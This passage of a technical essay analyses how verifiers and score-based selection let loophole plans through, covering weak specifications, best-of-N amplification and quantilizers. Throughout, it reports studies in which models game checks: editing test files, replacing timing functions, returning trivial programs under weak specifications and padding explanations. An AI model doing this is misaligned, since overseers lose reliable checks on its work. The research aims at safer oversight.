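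Silva and colleagues certified 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) as weak. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because most of them came from a collection for which a language model had deliberately written a weak specification alongside each strong one. In a smaller collection that people had labelled, 51 of 218 (23%) were weak. The labellers had marked 19 of those 51 as strong.

The problem also occurs in real verified systems. Silva and colleagues cite work on IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, the altered system still passed verification.

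If only one result is right for each input, a weak specification lets at least one wrong program pass, but μ(L) may still be tiny. For example, a model trying to solve the ladder problem might almost never write a program that always returns zero. If several results are equally acceptable, a weak specification may be harmless, and L may be empty. A strong specification permits only one result for each input, but that result can be wrong.

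In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 17.9% in Lean (a proof assistant). If the chance of success on a single attempt is no higher than these rates, the inflation factors are at least 1.5 for Dafny, 3.2 for Verus and 5.6 for Lean.

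Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and task source. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language. The share of wrong programs could be lower, since a program can be correct even if its specification is faulty. But in Dafny, at least, the models did give trivial solutions when specifications were weak.

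Weak specifications can also make the acceptance probability look reassuring. Bursuc and colleagues kept one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separate because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of these, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. Some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, but a weaker specification lowers the inflation factor and adds loopholes.

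Finding proofs is becoming easier. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote specifications and proofs that worked for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs within eight attempts. Tests with known answers exposed weak specifications even in verified programs. In *Re:Form* (2025), which trained a much smaller model to write Dafny, weak specifications accounted for 60 of 115 analysed failures, and the programs often passed verification anyway. A few examples with known answers take little effort to add and provide an extra check if they cover the behaviour the specification omits.

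### From wrong programs to harmful plans

A wrong program is only a stand-in for a plan that does physical or social harm. Unit tests try a program on a few inputs, so many wrong programs that pass them could not be proved correct against a good specification. The error rates for code therefore probably overstate how many violations of the written requirements a proof would miss.

These measured error rates may understate the difficulty with unmodelled harm. In the Llama example, the tests accept 25% of wrong programs and 67% of all programs, an acceptance ratio of about 0.37. A single round of filtering therefore cuts the error rate from 44% to 16%. The tests reduce errors this much because they check for the same errors that the researchers later count. A verifier doesn't check for unmodelled harm, so it may reject harmful plans no more often than harmless ones.

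The measured inflation factors are also small, ranging from about 1.2 to 5.6, and the loophole masses in the table are all above 10%. An ambitious planning task might have an inflation factor of a million and a loophole mass too small to appear in any of these experiments. The coding results can't show whether loopholes would become rarer at the same rate as acceptable plans over such a range.

A stricter standard would also be harder to find for plans than for programs. Researchers can run another thousand tests on a program in minutes, but a new delivery schedule might take months to affect a neighbourhood, and residents might disagree about whether it did any harm.

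## When choosing the best verified plan favours loopholes

Suppose the 100 accepted plans in the running example make up the whole verified set. A random draw from the restricted distribution picks the single loophole plan with probability 1%. A maximizer always picks the plan with the highest score, so its risk is either 0% or 100%. It picks a loophole exactly when

(highest score in L) > (highest score in the rest of S).

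If the two are equal, the outcome depends on how the maximizer breaks ties. The loophole mass μ(L) doesn't appear in this condition, so an exact maximizer would pick a loophole with the highest score even if the base distribution produced it only once in a trillion draws, or never.

If scores were unrelated to harm, the loophole would have a 1% chance of scoring highest among the 100 plans, so the maximizer would do no worse than a random draw. But the maximizer ignores the base probabilities. If the verified set also contained a million variants of the loophole, each with a negligible base probability, one of them would almost certainly score highest.

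### What it costs to avoid a harm

A clause that removed every loophole from the verified set S, and nothing else, would change the best available score from the maximum over S to the maximum over the harmless plans. Without the clause, a maximizer therefore picks a loophole exactly when adding the clause would lower that score. Any drop is enough, so the van would block the ambulance bay even to save one second.

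Avoiding harm often takes time, money or effort. A score that counts these costs but not the harm will favour the harmful plan. On the icy street, keeping 80 metres of clear road would have prevented the collision, but a van that leaves longer gaps usually arrives later.

The more kinds of harm the specification and the score omit, the more likely the best-scoring plan is to cause at least one of them. Suppose they omit ten, a plan can cause or avoid each one separately, and for each there is an independent 20% chance that avoiding it lowers the plan's score. The best-scoring plan then causes at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

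Benchmarks for GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips, usually check that a kernel's output is close enough to the right answer and then rank it by speed. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels that passed such a check without doing the work. The check allowed a fixed amount of error, which is too lenient when the right values are tiny. A language model wrote both kernels in ordinary sampling, with no pressure to optimize. Ranking by speed would favour kernels like these because skipping the work saves time.

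In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), where AI agents competed on the speed of their kernels, automatic checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, made kernels faster by calculating at lower precision than the task required and converting the result so that it passed. Another 3.3% replaced functions that measured the running time, which only made their kernels appear faster.

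Not every loophole scores well. A delivery plan might inconvenience customers in ways that nobody specified, but if it also leaves half the parcels undelivered, a maximizer will reject it. A fine for blocking the ambulance bay would make plans that block it less attractive to a planner that minimizes cost, even if the specification had no rule about ambulances.

### The best of N draws

Systems can rarely search the whole verified set. A common substitute is best-of-N sampling, which draws N plans from the base distribution, discards those the verifier rejects, and returns the remaining plan with the highest score. If no plan remains, the system abstains.

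In the terms of Wachi and colleagues, contamination is the risk from choosing an accepted plan at random, μ(L)/a, and amplification is any further risk from choosing by score.

In the simplest case, every loophole scores above every harmless accepted plan, so the system returns a loophole whenever it draws one. Let ε be the loophole mass μ(L). A single draw misses the loophole region with probability 1 − ε, and all N draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. The probability of returning a loophole is therefore

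1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The table applies this to the running example, where ε is 0.01% and the acceptance probability is 1%. Both columns count abstention as harmless.

| Number of draws | Risk with a random accepted plan | Risk with the highest-scoring accepted plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 1.0% | 99.3% |

No score can produce a higher risk than this, because the system can't return a loophole that it hasn't drawn. The risk from N draws is therefore at most Nμ(L) under any ranking, but the other limit, μ(L)/a, no longer holds.

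A loophole that scores highest is chosen however small its lead. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with two outputs, both of which pass the safety filter. The unsafe one has probability ε and a slightly higher score. The average errors of the filter and the score both shrink towards zero as ε does, so for small ε a developer who measured only these errors would find both models nearly perfect. Yet about 3/ε draws are enough for the unsafe output to be chosen 95% of the time.

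### Why the highest scores matter most

Usually some loopholes score well and others don't. For a threshold t, let A(t) be the probability that one draw is a harmless accepted plan with a score above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for loopholes. These are the upper tails of the two groups' scores. If the N draws include a loophole above t and no harmless accepted plan above t, the system must return a loophole. Hence

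risk ≥ (1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ.

Here (1 − A(t))ᴺ is the probability of drawing no harmless accepted plan above t. Subtracting the probability of drawing neither kind of plan above t gives the probability of drawing at least one loophole, but no harmless accepted plan, above t.

If t is the highest score that any harmless accepted plan can reach, A(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − B(t))ᴺ. If 1% of draws are loopholes that score above every harmless plan, the risk is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. The scores of the other loopholes don't affect this bound.

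The risk can approach 100% even without such a ceiling. Wachi and colleagues prove that this happens if the threshold t can rise with N so that the expected number of harmless accepted plans above it, N × A(t), falls to zero while the expected number of loopholes above it, N × B(t), grows without limit. This condition can hold even if loopholes have lower scores on average.

A simulation illustrates this. The filter accepts harmless plans in 39% of draws and loopholes in 1%, and correctly rejects the other 60%. A harmless plan has a true value of 0.8 and a loophole 0.2. The score is the true value plus a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for harmless plans and 1.0 for loopholes. These figures give the expected numbers per million draws.

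| Score above | Harmless accepted plans | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 195,000 | 2,743 |
| 1.2 | 8,873 | 1,587 |
| 1.4 | 526 | 1,151 |
| 1.6 | 12 | 808 |

Harmless plans are far more common than loopholes at ordinary scores, but above a score of 1.6, loopholes outnumber them 65 to one. In the simulation, choosing the best accepted plan returned a loophole 2.3% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 draws. The average true value of the returned plans fell from 0.786 to 0.2. When plans were instead chosen at random from those accepted, the share of loopholes stayed near its starting rate.

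Choosing between just two accepted plans would reduce the risk from 2.5% to about 1.4%, because the harmless plan still scores higher in most pairs that contain one harmless plan and one loophole. With more candidates, the loopholes' larger errors increasingly determine which plan scores highest, and the risk rises. Ranking could therefore appear to make a system safer in a test with only a few candidates, yet be dangerous at full scale.

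When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same error spread of 0.2, the loophole rate fell to zero by 32 draws. With a spread of 0.6 for loopholes, the rate reached 69.7% at 8,192 draws. Whether real scores have larger errors on loopholes depends on how people make the scores. Larger errors seem likely when developers have calibrated a score on ordinary plans, because loopholes may be unlike anything they tested.

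### Two reward models with opposite effects

Wachi and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling on language models. They took 714 test prompts from three collections of adversarial requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses. A reward model, trained to predict how highly people would rate a response, then ranked the ones that passed. Finally, the HarmBench classifier judged whether the top-ranked response was unsafe. The percentages below exclude cases where the system abstained.

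When the Beaver reward model ranked the responses, the share of top-ranked responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. It fell to 6.8% when the Skywork reward model ranked them instead. Both tests used the same responses, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

An unsafe response can be selected because no safe response passed the filter, or because it outscored the best safe one. With 256 draws, the lack of a safe response accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe selection rate under both reward models. Outscoring accounted for 11.7 points under Beaver and 5.3 under Skywork. Extra draws usually supplied at least one safe response, which made the first failure rarer, but under Beaver they also gave unsafe responses more chances to outscore the safe ones.

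Choosing the highest-scoring response can therefore lower the risk as well as raise it. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe responses, and Beaver to unsafe ones. As Beaver's scores improved, the responses got worse ratings from GPT-5-mini, which separately rated them and penalized unsafe and unhelpful ones.

A second safety filter, ShieldGemma, gave similar but weaker results. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8% under Beaver, and when both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter, the best unsafe one beat the best safe one 35% of the time.

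These increases are small compared with the simulation's. The filter accepted about 83% of responses on a separate set of prompts, so the inflation factor was only 1.2, and 256 draws is far fewer than 8,192. The Skywork result doesn't guarantee safety with more draws, because unsafe responses might still have the heavier tail at scores too rare to appear in 256. HarmBench is an imperfect classifier, so some apparent failures may be classification errors. Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on amplification for methods that stay close to the restricted distribution, and propose a sampler that does so.

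### Training against a checker

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers, a program marks each as pass or fail, and training makes the passing answers more likely. All passing answers earn the same reward, so training doesn't seem to favour any of them over the others. With a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal solution raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, as filtering does.

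In practice, a model can't reliably predict which of its answers will pass. It learns general strategies, and training in effect scores each strategy by its pass rate. Suppose a model attempts an honest solution 99% of the time, and 10% of those attempts pass. The other 1% of the time, it uses a shortcut that always passes. If we keep only the answers that pass, about 9% of them use the shortcut. Training the model for a high pass rate, with little or no penalty for departing from its original behaviour, can make it use the shortcut almost every time.

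Training therefore reinforces a shortcut only if it passes more often than honest work and the model tries it often enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an arithmetic experiment that fits both conditions. A checker that wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python" reduced the model's true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start.

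In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training them on tests they could cheat. Each task was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution and the file containing the tests, so it could pass by changing the target or by making the tests accept anything. Of eight models trained directly on the reward for passing, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

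Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, still cheated in almost none of its answers after this fine-tuning, but it cheated in 96% after reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

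An AI should not be able to tamper with the verifier that checks its plans, so a setting where the model can rewrite the tests is unrepresentative of plan verification. But the habit of exploiting tests also spread to ordinary programming exercises that the model had not trained on. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training and found that the rate of exploits rose by 32% to 170%. Those comparisons can't show which part of the training was responsible.

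*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that gives stronger evidence that the gap in the verifier is the cause. The task was to find a rule that explains why some toy trains travel east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. Lists became steadily more common with the weak verifier and stayed near zero with the strict one.

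They also tested finished models on tasks of increasing difficulty. Across all models, they counted 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the ambulance lane example, where harder tasks removed only good plans.

Formal proof doesn't remove the problem. In Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs that pass the Dafny verifier. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, on a scale where 1 means full verification and compiling alone earns partial credit. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of the tasks and found that it was exploiting weak specifications. One of these specifications had the same gap as the ladder specification, and the model's program for it returned zero.

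Another specification contained a function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The result was right, so this shortcut wouldn't harm the program's users, but the model learned little from it. Tan then removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications, and a new run peaked at 0.247. The remaining tasks were also harder, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the earlier reward came from loopholes. A model has more opportunities to exploit loopholes if it also writes the specification. In *Re:Form*, a model rewarded for specifications that matched existing code learned to write trivially weak ones, and the developers had to add a reward for stronger ones.

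As with Beaver and Skywork, a checker's ranking can matter more than its average error. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which factors had mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited factors were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant factors. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average. Faulty verifiers that still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones did no measurable harm.

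### Searches that learn from earlier attempts

The upper bound of Nμ(L) for best-of-N sampling assumes independent draws. Many planning systems use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues exclude these methods from their theory and suggest that such methods may amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-N sampling does, but they don't measure this.

Suppose a loophole requires 30 particular yes-or-no choices, so a uniform random draw finds it about once in a billion attempts. If each right choice raises the score and the verifier accepts every partial version, a search that changes one choice at a time and keeps the improvements will find the loophole after at most 30 changes. If only the complete set of 30 choices raises the score, the search gets no feedback from partial versions and may do no better than random draws.

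AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score well, found similar loopholes in mathematical problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), some of the verifiers checked only approximately, at separate points, a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. The search sometimes exploited these approximations instead of finding a genuine solution. A function can be positive at every point the verifier checks and negative in between, and if getting closer to such a function raises the score, the search can reach it gradually rather than by chance.

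## Limiting selection within the verified set

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It uses both scores and base probabilities, drawing at random from the top fraction q of plans ranked by score.

The fraction q refers to probability, not the number of plans. Suppose q is 10% and the three highest-scoring plans, in order, have base probabilities of 4%, 3% and 8%. The first two take up 7% of the distribution, so only 3 of the third plan's 8 percentage points count. Dividing each share by 10%, the quantilizer chooses the three plans with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and never chooses any other plan.

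No plan's share of the top fraction can exceed its whole base probability. If Q(y) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan y, then

Q(y) ≤ μ(y)/q.

As with filtering, multiplying both sides by a non-negative cost and adding up over all plans gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

A 10% quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as a plain draw from the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

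### The best score for a given limit

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when people know the base distribution's average harm, k, but not which plans cause it. In the worst case, a single plan y causes all of it, so that plan's harm must be k/μ(y). A method that chooses y with probability ν(y) then has an expected harm of k × ν(y)/μ(y). The method's worst-case expected harm is therefore k times its largest ratio ν(y)/μ(y), so to guarantee at most k/q, it must keep every ratio at or below 1/q.

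The quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap by raising the best plan's probability to its limit, then the second best plan's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%.

Carey points out that some natural compromises between imitation and optimization lack this guarantee. For example, a system could always pick the plan with the highest weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. If the base distribution spreads its probability over millions of slightly different plans, it gives each one a tiny probability, so the ratio of the system's probability to the base probability is enormous for the chosen plan.

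### Quantilizing the verified plans

In the verified set, the quantilizer ranks only accepted plans and draws from the top fraction q of the restricted distribution. Verification multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/a, and ranking multiplies it by at most a further 1/q, so

residual risk ≤ μ(L)/(qa).

With a = 1%, q = 10% and a loophole mass of one in a million, the combined factor is 1,000 and the risk is at most 0.1%. Choosing at random from the accepted plans would carry a risk of 0.01%. The quantilizer reaches 0.1% only if every loophole scores in the top tenth. If loopholes score like other accepted plans, the risk stays at 0.01%, and if none score in the top tenth, it is zero.

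The formula applies only if the system verifies plans before ranking them. Suppose the system instead takes the top tenth of all plans from the base distribution and then discards any that fail verification. High-scoring plans may be harder to verify. If the verifier accepts only 0.1% of the top tenth, the combined factor is 10,000.

A sampled version of the quantilizer is easy to build given a base distribution and a verifier, although GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The system collects m accepted plans and picks one at random from the k with the highest scores. Let κ = μ(L)/a be the risk when picking from all accepted plans at random. On average, mκ of the m plans are loopholes. Each has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, however high it scores, so the risk is at most mκ/k. With m = 100 and k = 10, the bound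 is 10κ, the same as for an exact 10% quantilizer.

Picking the best of ten accepted plans also has a limit of 10κ. At a = 1%, it takes about 1,000 draws from the base distribution, compared with 10,000 for the quantilizer. But the plans are worse, because 35% of the time none of the ten comes from the top tenth.

The actual risk depends on how loopholes score. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, loopholes have lower scores on average but larger errors, and choosing at random carries a 2.5% risk. Applying quantilizers of different strengths to the same figures gives these results.

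| Fraction q | Lowest score in the fraction | Actual risk | Limit, κ/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.8 | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 2.6% | 1.2 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.42% | 1.4 | 69% | 100% |
| 0.21% | 1.6 | 98.5% | 100% |

As with best-of-N sampling, mild selection lowers the risk here and strong selection raises it.

In this simulation, leaving out the highest scores as well would be safer. A random draw from the accepted plans that score between 0.8 and 1.2 has a risk of only 0.6%. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains why the standard design keeps the highest scores. If people know only the average harm, the harm could be anywhere in the ranking, so leaving out the highest-scoring plans lowers the score without improving the guarantee. The reply adds that cutting off the top can be optimal under a different assumption, in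 which the score becomes inaccurate more quickly. To choose the cutoff, developers would need some evidence about where the score starts to fail.

### A limit on the average ratio

Wachi and colleagues limit selection in another way. Let π be the distribution from which a method finally draws, and let w(y) = π(y)/μ(y | S) be the multiple by which ranking changes an accepted plan's probability. A quantilizer caps the largest w. Wachi and colleagues limit the average of w over the plans the method chooses, which is

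C = Σ π(y)²/μ(y | S).

C is 1 for random choice and grows as the method concentrates on fewer plans. The quantity C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They prove that

|risk − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

In the proof, w is a random variable with mean 1 and variance C − 1 under the restricted distribution. A second variable equals 1 for loopholes and 0 for other plans, so it has mean κ and variance κ(1 − κ). The change in risk is the covariance of the two, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

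This bound holds for any number of draws, unlike the limit of Nμ(L) for best-of-N sampling, but for rare harms it is much weaker than a cap on every ratio. If no plan straddles its cut-off, a 10% quantilizer also has C = 10, because every plan it can choose is ten times as likely as before. The table compares what the two limits allow.

| Risk under random choice, κ | Every ratio at most 10 | Only C at most 10 |
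|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.3% |

The ratio cap allows a risk proportional to κ, while the chi-squared bound allows a risk roughly proportional to √κ. Each time the harm becomes 100 times rarer, the chi-squared bound becomes ten times larger relative to the ratio cap's bound.

Risk can actually come close to the weaker limit. With κ = 0.01%, a method could make every loophole 301 times as likely and every other accepted plan 3% less likely. Its risk would be about 3%, but its C would be only 10, because it would still choose ordinary plans 97% of the time, and these keep the average ratio low. To guarantee a risk of 0.1% through C alone, we would have to hold C below about 1.008, which would allow almost no selection. A cap on every ratio, by contrast, limits how much more likely any set of plans can become, however rare the set is.

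### Penalizing concentration

Wachi and colleagues also propose a sampler, which they call constrained pessimistic sampling. It chooses the distribution over accepted plans that maximizes

average score − (β/2)(C − 1).

The sampler clips the scores to a fixed range, so that an extreme score counts for no more than the top of the range. It multiplies each accepted plan's probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, and sets λ so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. A larger β keeps them closer to the original probabilities. If two accepted plans are equally likely and score 1 and 0, the sampler chooses the higher-scoring plan 75% of the time when β = 1 and every time when β = 0.5.

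The chi-squared penalty comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). That paper gives a case where best-of-N sampling loses true reward at least in proportion to the square root of N, up to a fixed limit.

If R is the width of the clipped range, C is at most 1 + R/β. A step in the proof by Wachi and colleagues shows that no single multiplier can exceed 1 + R/β either. They don't use this as a separate safety bound, but it limits the risk to κ(1 + R/β), as with a quantilizer. In their simulation, R is 4 and β is 1, so the cap is 5. With κ = 2.5%, the cap limits the risk to 12.5%, while the chi-squared bound allows about 34%.

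The measured risk was lower than either, between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of draws up to 8,192. Weakening the penalty raised the risk at 8,192 draws to 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02, compared with nearly 100% for picking the best accepted plan.

With language models, the benefit depended on the reward model. When Beaver ranked the responses, the sampler's unsafe rate stayed closer to that of random choice than best-of-N's did. When Skywork ranked them, the sampler did worse than best-of-N, with 8.7% of its responses unsafe at 256 draws, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. The sampler followed Skywork's ranking less closely and so lost some of the safety the ranking provided. Wachi and colleagues accept that their guarantee limits the damage from a bad ranking but doesn't make the sampler safer in every case.

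### What the experiments found

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a quantilizing agent. Agents moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, and empty tiles worth 0.1. An agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent collected about as much apparent reward and far more true reward, but its results varied widely.

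The variation is unsurprising in such a small world. An agent that picks a random tile from those that seem to be worth at least 0.9 and stays on it ends up on a goal tile half the time if there is one goal and 80% of the time if there are four. The corrupt tile is a large share of the tiles that seem good, so a quantilizer can't make choosing it rare.

Carey's three games were harder. In each, he trained networks to imitate only the recordings with the highest faulty scores, from the top half down to the top 1%. The quantilizers beat the reward-maximizing agents on the true measure in all three games. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the comparison with plain imitation was mixed. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, while larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers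 did somewhat worse than imitation.

These results don't match the theory very well. Only Video Pinball met the theorem's condition that the unstated part of the reward is never positive, yet quantilization helped most in Hopper. Carey suggests two sources of error: the agents had only a sample of human play, and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer. The samples were also small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. A network trained on so few can behave in ways that none of the players did, and then the cap of 1/q no longer applies.

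In a related experiment, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ranked up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, subtracting a penalty for responses that were unlike familiar ones. Under heavy selection, true quality declined less with this penalty than with the chi-squared method or two other ways of softening best-of-N. Combining the penalty with those methods gave about the same stability as the penalty alone. This suggests that some loopholes can be detected because they are unusual, a signal that a quantilizer can't use within its top fraction. But the penalty gives no guarantee about harmful plans that look ordinary.

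### A few bits of optimization

A 2021 post listed on GreaterWrong equates a quantilizer with an optimizer whose output is limited. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one plan in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so an optimizer that can only output a position among the first 1/q or so entries will do roughly as well as the quantilizer. Specifying that position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.3 bits for a 10% quantilizer. On this view, quantilization is just a restriction on an AI's output, and people had already found such restrictions unsatisfactory.

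The equivalence fairly describes how much selection takes place, and it extends to verification. With a = 1% and q = 10%, the two steps together apply about ten bits of selection. An optimizer that picks from 1/q randomly drawn plans is doing best-of-N sampling, and its risk has the same bound of κ/q. This limit on bits is safe because the plans are drawn from a trusted distribution. But an optimizer that can use its ten bits to write any short program lacks this protection, since one short program might be far more harmful than any of the drawn plans.

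A short plan can also hand the work to something more powerful, such as "run this optimizer and do what it recommends". According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer can avoid this if the base distribution treats delegating to a maximizer as bizarre. That protection is weaker for delivery vans, because human dispatchers use route-planning software every day. The verifier would have to reject such a plan unless it could prove that anything the software recommended would meet the specification. Even then, the software could search for loopholes in the specification.

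Taylor also identified repeated choices as a weakness. Suppose some harm needs a particular kind of plan on six days in a row, and each day the base distribution produces that kind 1% of the time. The probability of all six is one in a trillion. A separate 10% quantilizer each day could raise it to one in a million, while a single quantilizer that ranks complete six-day plans could raise it only to one in 100 billion. Daily quantilizing avoids this problem when each day's harm depends only on that day's plan, because the total expected harm is still at most ten times the base distribution's.

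### Costs without a limit

A bound on average harm is useless if the base distribution's average harm is infinite or impossible to estimate. Suppose 1% of plans do harm of severity 1, 0.1% do harm of severity 10, and so on, with each tenfold increase in severity being ten times rarer. Each level of severity then adds 0.01 to the average. Developers who inspect a million plans would miss most of the levels, and if there is no highest severity, the average is infinite.

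Developers can still bound the probability of each level of harm. In this example, the base distribution produces harms of severity one million or more about once in 90 million plans. With a combined factor of 1,000, the probability of such a harm is at most about one in 90,000. People can then decide whether to accept that probability without estimating the average.

Unstated benefits cause more trouble because, as with filtering, they can hide losses in the average. Suppose the unmodelled effects of delivery plans cost people one minute on average, but some plans save them up to two minutes. If the limit on benefits is b, Carey's version of the theorem limits the expected loss to

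k/q + b(1 − q)/q,

which is 28 minutes for a 10% quantilizer, compared with ten minutes if there are no hidden benefits. If both benefits and losses are unlimited, Carey proves that every method except a plain draw from the base distribution can lose any amount. Filtering has then already given up the guarantee, and choosing at random among the verified plans doesn't restore it.

The opposite case, where unstated benefits may be unlimited but no unstated loss can exceed a known amount, favours stronger selection. Either maximizing or imitating then gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between is never better than both. For example, if the worst unstated loss for a van is a small parking fine, choosing the best plan is worthwhile when it saves enough money to cover the fine.

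### When the useful fraction is too small

If people accept a risk of at most δ, the guarantee requires

q ≥ κ/δ.

With κ = 0.01% and δ = 0.1%, q can be as low as 10%. If κ is also 0.1%, q has to be 100%, which rules out any ranking. If only the best one in 1,000 verified plans is good enough for a task, κ would have to be at most one in a million.

Moving the score requirement into the specification doesn't reduce the combined factor. If developers replace the 10% quantilizer with a clause that demands a score in the top tenth, the quantilizer's factor of ten disappears, but the acceptance probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the combined factor is still 1,000. That factor depends on the total base probability of the eligible plans. Developers could look for a base distribution that produces good plans more often, but they would need new evidence about its loopholes.

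*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some useful strength of selection exists. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed objective causes a catastrophe unless people specify the objective with an astronomical number of bits. But if the agent optimizes weakly enough, the same objective can improve on what people would achieve without it.

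This selection strength is difficult to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves the true reward. The paper also describes cases where the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls at first and then rises. Developers who can measure the true reward can tune q to stop near the threshold. They have no such measure for unmodelled harm, and a small trial might show only the improvement that comes before the decline.

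### When random choice is worth it

With q = 1, the quantilizer draws at random from all the verified plans. This loses any benefit of ranking them by score, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the scores vary and how bad a loophole would be.

Suppose the verified plans save between 0 and 60 minutes of driving, spread evenly. Random choice saves 30 minutes on average, and a quantilizer saves 60 − 30q. Let H be the harm from a loophole, measured in minutes of driving that people would give up to avoid it. In the worst case, the expected harm is Hκ/q. The difference between the saving and this harm is largest at

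q = √(Hκ/30),

or at q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With κ = 0.01%, the best choices are as follows.

| Harm from a loophole, H | Expected harm under random choice | Best q |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 minutes | 1 minute | 18% |
| 100,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 58% |
| 300,000 minutes or more | 30 minutes or more | 100% |

Random choice is best here if its own expected harm is at least 30 minutes, which is the gap between an average plan and the best one. At that level, the expected harm cancels the whole saving, so people should also ask whether to use the system at all. If the plans differed by only a minute or two, a much smaller harm would justify random choice.

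The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the loopholes get the highest scores. Developers with good evidence that high scores correlate with safety, as Skywork's scores did over 256 draws, can choose a smaller q, which may lower the risk. Without that evidence, q = 1 is the sensible choice if the specification already requires everything people need from the plan, because a higher score would then add little.

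## Estimating the residual risk before use

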